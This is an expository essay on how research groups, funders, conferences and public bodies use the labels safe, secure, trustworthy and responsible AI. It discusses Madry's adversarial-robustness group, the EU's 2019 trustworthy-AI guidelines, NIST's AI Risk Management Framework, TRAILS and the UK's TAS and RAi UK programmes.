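# What Research Groups Mean by Safe, Secure, Trustworthy and Responsible AI

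## What a label does for a research group

University groups that study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail commonly describe their work as safe, secure, trustworthy or responsible AI. These labels overlap, and groups with the same methods often choose different ones. The words "safe" and "secure" also each have two established meanings. The choice of label has practical effects because funders, reviewers, students, university administrators and journalists usually see the label before the research and draw conclusions from it.

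Aleksander Madry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could have chosen from many labels for its narrow subject, which was why machine-learning models fail on altered inputs. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Developers train an image model on many photographs, each paired with the name of the object in it, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it can name the objects in new photographs. MIT News reported that soon after Madry joined MIT in 2015, his group published several papers showing how easily someone can trick such models. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model names the wrong object. The altered photograph is called an adversarial input or adversarial example.

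Robustness is a model's ability to keep its performance steady when inputs or conditions change, by chance or by attack. *3Q*, a 2018 MIT News interview with Madry, gives an example of a chance change, in which a disaster reduces the data that emergency rooms supply and a medical model that ignores the shift becomes unreliable. An attack is a harder test because the attacker looks for the input on which the model does worst. Madry described his research as a move from average-case to worst-case performance. For example, a model might name 95 of 100 ordinary photographs correctly, but only 5 after an attacker alters them. Madry's group worked on improving the second result, whereas most developers had worked on the first. The main remedy at the time was adversarial training, in which developers alter photographs to fool the model during training and teach it the right answers for them.

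The *Machine Learning* reading list for Stanford's STATS 385 includes four of the group's papers from 2018 and 2019, among them *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. None of the four titles contains the word safe, secure, trustworthy or responsible. The group, or someone on its behalf, used those words when they had to explain what the research was for.

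The US National Science Foundation funded the work as security research from August 2018 to July 2021, under a programme named Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. The project summary in CPS-VO's *SaTC*, an online archive entry for the award, warns of malicious tampering and sets the goal of "robust and secure" machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded it as safety research. It recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Madry's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. MIT News used the label "trustworthy", introducing Madry as a lead faculty member of the Trustworthy AI initiative at the university's computer science laboratory.

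The evidence for "responsible" is thinner, because it is an adverb in a mission statement rather than a grant. *Our Mission*, from the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, which Madry directed, sets the aim of systems "safe, robust, and reliable enough to be confidently and responsibly deployed". Still, the group could have taken the label without changing its experiments, because a hospital that wants to act responsibly needs to know when its diagnostic model fails, and the group's tests are a way to find out.

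### Language models, alignment, misuse and benchmarks

Madry's early papers dealt mostly with images, but much current work concerns language models. A language model is a machine-learning model that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Given "The capital of France is", it will probably continue with "Paris". Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model in its simplest form as mostly data with some code. It is a file of billions of numbers that other software loads and runs. An engineer therefore cannot look for a faulty line as in an ordinary program, and researchers learn a good deal about failures by testing.

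Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what its designers or users intend. If a company rewards a customer-service model for short conversations, the model may learn to end conversations before it has solved the customer's problem. Nobody attacked the model, and it scores well on the company's measure, but it does not do what the company wanted. Researchers disagree about whose intentions count. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda for the whole field, notes that some use "alignment" to mean agreement with a particular user and others use it to mean agreement with the values of society.

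The difference matters for misuse, which is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot how to synthesise a dangerous chemical and gets a correct answer has misused a system that did what its user intended. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and attackers then search for wordings that get past the refusal. These wordings are a different form of adversarial input. The National Science Foundation project defined adversarial inputs as almost indistinguishable from natural data, which suits photographs. In a later grant to Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, Open Philanthropy defined them as inputs that someone has optimised to make a model err. This broader definition also covers a line of gibberish that no reader would take for an ordinary question.

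A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can compare models tested in different laboratories. RobustBench, which a group at the University of Tübingen helps to maintain, is a benchmark for robustness against adversarial inputs. The Tübingen group also wrote Auto-Attack, a combination of several attacks that needs no manual tuning. A robustness score depends heavily on the quality of the attack, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust.

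### Who reads the label

Programme officers, who manage grants for public agencies and foundations, have to decide whether a proposal is in scope. In a call for research on AI safety, Coefficient Giving sorted the topics it would fund into five clusters, one of them adversarial machine learning. It starred its favourite topics, used a dagger to mark those with a high bar, and said its selection favoured areas its own evaluators knew. Work on adversarial inputs can therefore count as safety research, but evaluators still consider the specific topic. Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, has a looser rule in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. The agenda's questions set the scope, but the foundation also welcomes proposals that match none of them word for word if they clearly serve the scientific aim of a section.

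Madry's two grants suggest that a grant officer wants the label to give a reason to fund the work. Both grants funded research on adversarial robustness, but the public agency's reason was that attackers could tamper with systems in critical use, while the foundation's was the risk from more advanced AI. A group that sent both funders the same introduction would probably puzzle one of them.

Reviewers, the researchers who judge papers for a conference or journal, use the label to decide what evidence to ask for. *AI Safety vs. AI Security (2025)* assigns unintentional failures to safety, whose researchers rely on methods such as robust testing, and deliberate attacks to security, whose researchers model the attacker and build cryptographic defences. A security reviewer will therefore look for a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A safety engineer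 will look for hazards, which are system states that lead to harm in some conditions. Madry's group had planned formal threat models for its security grant, but a test on altered photographs does not by itself show how a car or a hospital could harm someone.

At the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the requirements for papers in a special track have changed with the track's name. A paper on altered photographs would have fitted three of its special tracks, each with a different name. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* opened the 2023 track to work on the theory and practice of safety and robustness. For 2024, AAAI announced a track on "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI". Papers in that track had to both make a fundamental contribution and apply to the complexity of the real world, according to the text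 posted online by CeRAI, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

AAAI (2025) set up an AI alignment track for its 2026 conference. The track listed robustness and security among its topics but had its own review criteria. Reviewers asked whether a paper addressed a problem central to safe and secure AI that is aligned with human values, and whether it placed itself within the alignment literature. Authors had to choose their track in advance, because the organisers allowed no transfers to or from the main track. A careful paper on image models could lose marks in the alignment track for citing only security research. The label "trustworthy" brings further requirements. AAAI's *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts*, a call for a meeting in November 2026, seeks evidence, metrics and bounds for nine properties, including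 fairness, privacy and accountability as well as robustness.

Prospective students and colleagues read the label to find out which community they would be joining and which skills they would need. Sidhpurwala and colleagues place safety problems where computer science meets philosophy and cognitive science, and say that security work calls for people who know cryptography, network security and attacks on machine learning. But the label is an unreliable guide to a particular laboratory. The Tübingen group presents adversarial robustness as part of "truly trustworthy machine learning", while QUB ML Lab at Queen's University Belfast lists it under "AI Safety and Evaluation". The SPY Lab (Secure and Private AI Lab) at ETH Zurich says that it studies security, privacy and trustworthiness, and that it designs attacks to improve safety. AIML Lab's *Responsible & Trustworthy AI*, which has two of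 the labels in its title, describes a related programme in Darmstadt on keeping machine learning dependable and accountable in use.

A student who searched for only one of these words would miss most of the groups. Florian Tramèr, who heads the Zurich lab, is easier to find because he appears under several. His page at MATS, a training programme for newcomers to AI safety research, lists his interests as computer security, cryptography and machine-learning security. Schmidt Sciences files him under "AI Safety Science" on one profile page and under "Science of Trustworthy AI" on another. Labels also matter beyond recruitment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a field's boundaries influence who works with whom and whom the public regards as an expert.

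Deans and laboratory directors have to decide where a research group belongs. For a project from Madry's group, MIT's computer science laboratory uses more than one heading. MIT CSAIL's *Andrew Ilyas*, the staff page of a graduate student on the project, lists the project under "AI & ML" and "Security & Cryptography", with cybersecurity as its area of impact. The label may matter more when a university assigns a new post or a floor of offices, because these usually have to go to one department.

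Journalists often have only a group's name to go on, and they treat a change of name as news. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The National (2026) correctly reported that the organisation had dropped the word "safety", and NIST did announce a shift towards measurement, innovation and adoption. But the agency also said that some earlier work would continue. It restarted a task group on chemical and biological security, and another group's remit includes the susceptibility of language models to attack, so readers would be wrong to infer from the new name that all such work had stopped.

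The press also has trouble with "security", which has more than one meaning. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts universally took "AI security" to mean protecting models from external threats, and that only "safety" was loosely defined. But *AI Security Priorities* records another use of "AI security", for the implications of advanced AI for national security, and ranks a standard vocabulary ninth by cost-effectiveness among its proposals.

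### Six senses of four labels

| Label | Sense | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Required properties | AI that meets a list of requirements in a policy framework, such as reliability, privacy and fairness |
| Responsible AI | Conduct | How the people and organisations that build and use AI behave, including who answers for harm |
| Safe AI | Safety engineering | Finding how a whole system could cause harm and showing that the risk is acceptably low |
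| Safe AI | Catastrophic-risk safety | Preventing very large harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control |
| Secure AI | Adversarial security | Protecting a system against a deliberate attacker with stated goals, knowledge and abilities |
| Secure AI | National security | Threats to a state, such as AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks |

Madry's group could offer every reader the same evidence, a model that correctly identifies more altered photographs than its predecessor. A security reviewer can check that result against a threat model. It is less clear how useful the result is to a reader who expects fairness, protection against a catastrophe, or a person accountable for a wrong diagnosis. What does a group promise when it adopts each label, and does the group keep that promise in its work under that label?

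## Trustworthy AI in the EU guidelines and the NIST framework

A group that calls its work trustworthy AI is usually referring to a list of properties, and two of the best-known lists come from public bodies. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published one in 2019, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the other in 2023. Both lists include safety and security, so a researcher who works on either property can fairly use the label, but may deal with only a small part of each list.

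### The EU guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It released a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments in an open consultation, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are voluntary. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, meaning that it complies with applicable laws and regulations; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social environment.

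According to the group's text as reproduced on The IT Law Wiki, it included robustness because AI systems can cause harm even when their makers mean well. The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient. For example, a betting app that complied with gambling law and never crashed would be lawful and robust, but few people would call it ethical if its recommendations steered compulsive gamblers towards bigger stakes.

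To get from these components to something a developer could act on, the group started with fundamental rights and chose four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reached a decision. From the principles the group derived seven requirements, which Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, an entry in an online library, lists by name:

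- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system, and a person can supervise it or overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, resists attack, and has a fallback plan for failures.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data, check its quality and control who can see it.
- Transparency: developers keep records of how they built the system, can explain its decisions, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.
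- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible, and consult the people it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and its makers consider its environmental cost.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can inspect it, and people it has harmed can seek redress.

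The December 2018 draft had ten requirements. The group reduced these to seven in the final text, partly by merging robustness and safety, which had been separate. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes the final framework as more streamlined than the draft and more detailed on how to reconcile conflicting ethical requirements.

The last chapter of the guidelines is a list of assessment questions for developers and for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. The Commission planned to try out the list in the summer of 2019, and the group was to review it in early 2020, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the security questions is whether the developers have considered the kinds of attack to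 which their system is vulnerable. A developer can truthfully answer yes without having run an attack, so a completed list is weaker evidence than a measured result such as the accuracy of Madry's models on altered photographs.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its Recital 27 lists the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines as non-binding ethical principles. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the reasons for the rules and does not itself create duties. Legislators used Recital 27 to encourage designers to apply the principles where possible and to make them a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

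Several of the requirements also have counterparts in the Act's binding articles on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 covers data governance and requires data to be examined for bias. Article 13 covers transparency, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act treats environmental well-being less strongly, mainly in its provisions on voluntary codes. Research on the energy use of AI therefore addresses a requirement on the 2019 list, as research on robustness does, but it relates less closely to companies' legal duties.

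Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, take measures against. A university group that measures how a model performs on altered inputs could therefore produce evidence that a manufacturer could use directly once the duties apply, but the group would have to test the manufacturer's own system under conditions like those in which it is used.

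### NIST's seven characteristics

The AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's introductory page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The first part explains risk and defines trustworthiness. The second describes four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that organisations use to assign responsibility, identify risks in context, test for them and act on the results.

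NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest. A system is valid when objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific use. It is reliable when it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A model that finds tumours on one hospital's scans may be valid there but still need new evidence before a hospital with different scanners uses it.

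NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification. A safe system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Anyone who claims a system is safe must therefore state the conditions, because a delivery robot that is safe in an empty warehouse may not be safe on a street. The definition covers dangerous states, which are close to what safety engineers call hazards, as well as actual injuries. A robot that rolls into a crowded corridor with failed brakes has reached a dangerous state even if it hits nobody.

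The practical advice in the safety section also comes from engineering. NIST recommends rigorous simulation, testing in the setting where the system will be used, live monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that stops behaving as intended. It advises developers to take cues from transport and healthcare. The most severe harm mentioned in the section is serious injury or death. Loss of human control over advanced AI is not discussed, although being able to shut a system down would matter there too.

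NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. For a hospital's diagnostic model, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot extract patients' records from it, integrity means that nobody can secretly alter it, and availability means that doctors can use it when they need it. NIST lists adversarial examples, data poisoning (in which an attacker plants misleading material in the training data) and the theft of models or data through the interface that users query as common concerns.

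A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment or use, or at least degrade safely. If a hospital's network failed, for example, a resilient diagnostic model might warn the staff that it could give no result, while a less resilient one might guess from an incomplete scan. Security includes resilience and also covers ways to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks. A power cut therefore tests only resilience, while an attack that locks the hospital out of its computers also tests security. Both definitions concern the protection of the AI system and its surroundings, and neither covers national security.

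Robustness fits awkwardly into this scheme because NIST discusses it under validity and reliability but puts adversarial examples under security. Work like Madry's therefore falls under one characteristic or the other, depending on whether the input was changed by chance or by an attacker.

The NIST framework distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, transparency would let her learn that a model scored her application and which records it used. Explainability would let her see how the model combined her income and debts, and interpretability would let her understand why her score was low and what it means for her.

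NIST acknowledges that fairness is harder to define because ideas of it differ among cultures and may change with the application. The agency distinguishes three kinds of bias: systemic bias, which can come from institutions and society; computational and statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people use a system's information. All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Reducing them does not necessarily make a system fair, since its predictions may be balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities still cannot use it.

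The characteristics can also conflict. NIST notes that techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are scarce. For example, a hospital might add random noise to its records so that nobody can identify a patient. With a million records the noise largely cancels out, but with only forty patients who share a rare disease, it may hide the pattern a model needs. The model would then serve those patients worse than everyone else, so protecting privacy would make it less fair. Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy, but NIST says that how to resolve the conflict depends on the values at stake in the particular case, and asks organisations to decide openly and justify their choice.

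### The two lists compared

Both lists have seven items, but the items do not match one for one.

| EU requirement (2019) | Closest NIST characteristic (2023) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | NIST mentions human intervention under validity and safety |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | NIST divides the EU item among three characteristics |
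| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | The EU item also covers the quality of data and access to it |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | NIST separates explanation from transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The EU item also covers consulting the people a system affects |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | NIST includes damage to the environment in its definition of "safe" |
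| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | NIST joins accountability to transparency |

NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft that the agency issued for comment, matches all seven of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to terms in the proposed AI Act, for example fairness to "non-discrimination" and security to "cybersecurity". But because the table's rows are NIST's own characteristics, it has no row for human oversight, which has its own article in the final Act. A reader who relied on the draft would therefore overestimate how closely NIST and the EU agree.

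Safety is one of NIST's seven characteristics, and security and resilience together form another. The EU list puts safety and security under a single requirement and treats resistance to attack as one part of technical robustness. A laboratory that studies only attacks can still call its field trustworthy AI, since its results bear on an item in each list, but it would need much more evidence to call a particular system trustworthy. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not ensure trustworthiness, and that a system's trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. NIST also accepts that all seven rarely apply in one setting, since a machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones, for example, raises few privacy questions.

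### The framework since 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. A notice at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) repeats the instruction and adds that a revision is in progress. As of early October 2026, NIST had not replaced version 1.0.

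The request does not affect the definitions of "safe", "secure" and "resilient", since none of them mentions those subjects. It is more likely to affect fairness, because NIST's section on fairness discusses equality and equity, and the govern function includes a category that gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. A revision could keep all seven characteristics and still require less of organisations on fairness. Groups that cite NIST's list to support work on discrimination would then have a weaker official basis for it, while groups that work on attacks might notice little change.

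NIST has kept the word "trustworthy" in the meantime. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile, a version of the framework adapted to a particular sector or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, based on the need for systems that are "worthy of trust". Its reasons for using AI there include safety, security and reliability.

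In "trustworthy AI", the term "artificial intelligence" is less settled than the adjective. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that an executive order has directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the version of 30 September 2026 still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. It is unclear what the revised framework will be called.

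NIST is also reconsidering how to divide safety from security in its guidance on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may split the guidance into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The 2023 framework discussed misuse under resilience, in the same characteristic as security, but the new plan would group it with malfunctions. A laboratory that studies how people get dangerous instructions out of chatbots could keep the label "trustworthy" under either arrangement, but it would have more trouble deciding whether its subject was security.

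### TRAILS, a university institute with the label

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) began in May 2023 with a $20 million award from the National Science Foundation and NIST, months after NIST published its own list of what trustworthiness involves. Its members are the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University.

TRAILS (2025) names four lines of research: participatory AI design, methods, sense-making and governance. In participatory design, the people who will use or be affected by a system help decide what it should do. The four lines describe ways of finding out what people need from a system and of overseeing it. A project under any of them might concern privacy, fairness or safety, so none corresponds to a single characteristic in NIST's list.

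The institute gives seed grants to projects that should later attract outside funding. In July 2025 it announced seven, each between $50,000 and $150,000 and together worth just over $750,000. Some are computer science projects. Adam Aviv, Jan Tolsdorf and Michelle Mazurek are developing open-source tools for people and organisations to test properties of language models that depend on the user and the context. Jordan Boyd-Graber and Mohit Iyyer are collecting difficult questions that involve images as well as text, because many existing test sets are artificial or easy to game. They will compare skilled people's answers with those of AI models.

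Other grants went to research that a laboratory for adversarial robustness would be unlikely to do. Valerie Reyna, Sarah Edelson and Robert Brauneis plan three sets of experiments on how potential jurors judge the similarity of two works in copyright disputes. They will vary whether the works share a general impression or surface details, and how the case description explains what the computer did to the original. Erica Gralla and Rebecca Hwa will use data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to study how people used news, social networks, government updates and language models in deciding to evacuate. Another team will ask young people, parents and teachers what they understand by AI literacy.

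One of the seven projects comes close to safety engineering. Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University observes that many schemes for governing AI concentrate on the model or its data. More mature fields have layers of governance that deal with different risks at different levels. She plans to map how several of these fields do this and apply the lessons to AI. She could have presented the project as AI safety, but TRAILS counts it as governance.

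The copyright project fits the EU's "lawful" component better than any of NIST's seven characteristics, and the work on AI literacy is closest to what the EU calls human agency. So even an institute that NIST helped to fund does not limit its work to NIST's list. Perhaps two or three of the projects test for any of the seven characteristics, and most of the others study people.

TRAILS was still making grants in July 2025, its third round, and expected the teams to find further funding elsewhere. By then, a first-round project on AI tools for teaching had led to a $4.5 million grant from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation. The National Science Foundation normally funds its AI institutes for five years, which would take the original award into 2028.

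### What readers can infer from the label

A programme officer will read "trustworthy AI" first of all as a sign that a project is relevant to policy. The properties come from documents that governments wrote or commissioned, so a group can point to the article of the AI Act or the NIST characteristic that its results bear on. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of documents that relate the framework to other standards, includes *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to connect NIST's properties with the stages of a product's development. The list also includes comparisons with Japanese and Singaporean guidance, so university researchers can use the vocabulary in several countries, with some care over terms.

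Readers who see the label "trustworthy" can also expect broad research, and probably social scientists or lawyers on the team. The TRAILS grants fit this description, although the Tübingen group and Schmidt Sciences use the word for more technical programmes.

The promise of testable properties is the most useful of these signals but also the least consistent, because some properties are easier to test than others. A group can report error rates for accuracy, and it can test robustness by comparing performance before and after a change. For fairness, it must first choose among disputed standards, and NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds for all the characteristics to human judgement. Two groups could call a model fair and mean different things, so a peer would need to see the chosen standard as well as the score. The list is at least specific enough that bibliometric researchers have built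 keyword searches on it.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, argued in an April 2019 article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense and a marketing story from industry. He had also worked on a list of AI uses that Europe should never allow, and complained that the final guidelines had softened these "red lines" into examples of critical concerns. Still, he judged the compromise the best document of its kind in the world.

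His conceptual point depends on a distinction between trust and mere reliance, which Annette Baier had already drawn in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Kant's neighbours were said to set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed at home one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, since he had never agreed to tell them the time. We rely on an alarm clock in the same way. If only a person can betray trust, then when a diagnostic model fails a patient, only its makers or the hospital can have betrayed her.

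The best reply to Metzinger is that both lists cover more than the machine. The expert group wrote that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system throughout its life, and it made accountability a requirement. NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept and ties it to the decisions of those who build AI systems. The international specification from which NIST took its definition of "safe" defines trustworthiness, for its own purposes, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for saying that people have good evidence for relying on a system and that someone is accountable to them if it fails. Metzinger could call the field "reliable and accountable AI" instead without changing any of the experiments.

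The reply is weaker against his other worry, that good, robust AI would make the unethical conduct of an untrustworthy company or government more effective. Face recognition that works in poor light and despite disguises is more robust, and therefore more useful to a repressive police force. The full EU list includes human agency, fairness and privacy, so it gives grounds for objecting to such a system, while a robustness score alone does not. A group that publishes only that score under the label "trustworthy" doesn't tell readers who will use the system or for what.

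## Responsible AI in companies and in a British research programme

The term "responsible AI" refers to work on how people and organisations behave when they build and use AI, and it came to universities from business. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, Tollon and Vallor (2025) date the term to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it for research on making their products fit social expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Their study is part of BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a £15.9 million programme at the University of Edinburgh that runs from 2022 to 2028 and brings arts and humanities researchers into the field.

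### From companies to universities

Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the consultancies PwC and Accenture have all written responsible AI principles since 2017. Microsoft's are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Most of these also appear in the EU and NIST lists, so the content of the principles does not explain why companies chose "responsible" over "trustworthy".

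Companies could also have said "ethical". Academics were already publishing on AI ethics, and the number of articles a year with both AI and ethics in the title rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020. Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" suited companies because it sounds good without raising open questions. Managers who ask whether it is ethical to rank job applicants by machine may have to answer no, but if they ask whether they are doing it responsibly, they can test the software for bias, fill in an impact assessment and go ahead. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Tollon and Vallor infer the motive from the meanings of the words and from published principles, and report no interviews with the people who chose the label.

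Universities had their own precedent in responsible research and innovation, a European approach to governing new technology that took shape between about 2011 and 2013. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described it in 2013 as taking care of the future by collectively managing science and innovation today. Scholars applied it to synthetic biology and computing. Academics who encountered "responsible AI" a few years later could therefore take it for the same approach applied to AI and overlook its commercial origin.

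The label "responsible AI" soon merged with "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI". By 2019 companies, governments and other organisations had published more than 80 sets of guidelines, often in overlapping language. Policymakers liked the EU expert group's word, "trustworthy", and "responsible" came into use alongside it because developers have to earn trust through their conduct. Companies also funded universities, as when Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years in 2019 for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Tollon and Vallor now distinguish four things called responsible AI: a research agenda across disciplines, an ambition to govern AI, a desired type of product, and a community of people with a stake in the subject.

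### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

In Britain, Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of AI, led a "trustworthy" programme and then a "responsible" one. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, started the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme in 2020 with £33 million from its Strategic Priorities Fund. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones and robots, sense their surroundings and act with little or no human control. Ramchurn led the programme's central hub with colleagues from Nottingham and King's College London, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020).

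Seven research groups, called nodes, were meant to work with the hub on one theme each. The University of Southampton's *Chair in Emerging Technologies, Susan Gourvenec, part of leadership team* (2020) included responsibility among the themes, but when the research began there were only six nodes, and none was for responsibility. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* names their leaders: Shane Windsor at Bristol for functionality, Subramanian Ramamoorthy at Edinburgh for governance and regulation, Radu Calinescu at York for resilience, Helen Hastie at Heriot-Watt for trust, Reza Mousavi at Leicester for verifiability, and Neeraj Suri at Lancaster for security.

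TAS returned to the missing theme in 2022 by funding four projects on responsibility. It also funded applied work such as DAISY, in which researchers from York and Southampton and a Yorkshire hospital trust worked on a prototype robot that helps to assess patients arriving at an emergency department. They hoped to shorten waiting times and reduce doctors' workload.

### Responsible AI UK

In December 2022 UKRI was inviting bids for a new national programme called *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*. It offered a single award of up to £25 million to cover 80% of the full economic cost, with the university paying the rest, as is usual in Britain. The full cost would then be up to £31.25 million, which probably explains why the announcements give a figure of £31 million. The grant was to run from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, according to a notice for researchers at the University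 of Cambridge (2022).

In June 2023 UKRI announced that Ramchurn's consortium had won £31 million for Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). The programme, which Southampton leads, was set up to fund multidisciplinary research, advise policymakers, train people and connect universities with businesses. Within days, others described the award in different terms. The UK government's press release was headed *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, and Times Higher Education reported the award under the headline *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023).

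UKRI's announcement does not mention TAS, and the money came from a different source, the Technology Missions Fund. RAi UK is therefore a separate grant, won in competition, and not formally a second phase of TAS. In practice, it inherited much from TAS. UKRI had asked bidders to connect research it was already funding, and RAi UK's *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) lists Ramchurn as both chief executive of the new programme and director of the TAS hub. The four responsibility teams met in Edinburgh in July 2023 and issued a joint declaration, which is now on RAi UK's website as the *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*.

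The subject widened from autonomous systems to AI in general, and the largest grants were organised by sector of society, whereas the TAS nodes had mostly been organised by properties of machines. RAi UK offered three to five grants of between £2 million and £3.5 million for its main "keystone" projects. The winners announced in May 2024 work on health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. UKRI funded two more projects, on how responsible AI can raise productivity and on how the public can have more say in the technology, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. It is hard to know how much of this change came from the new name, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and a programme that began the next year would probably have looked beyond robots and cars anyway.

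### People and systems

"Trustworthy" usually describes a system, while "responsible" describes the people who build, sell or use it. Two researchers at Northeastern University in Boston prefer "responsible" partly for this reason. In *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?* (Lynch, 2022), Ricardo Baeza-Yates said he would have worried if someone had offered him "trustworthy aviation" a century ago, because a thing that works does not need the adjective. He noted that the law can already hold institutions responsible as well as people, so a hospital can be responsible although its software cannot. His colleague Cansu Canca said "responsible AI" is shorthand for responsible development and use, and admitted that people could still misread it.

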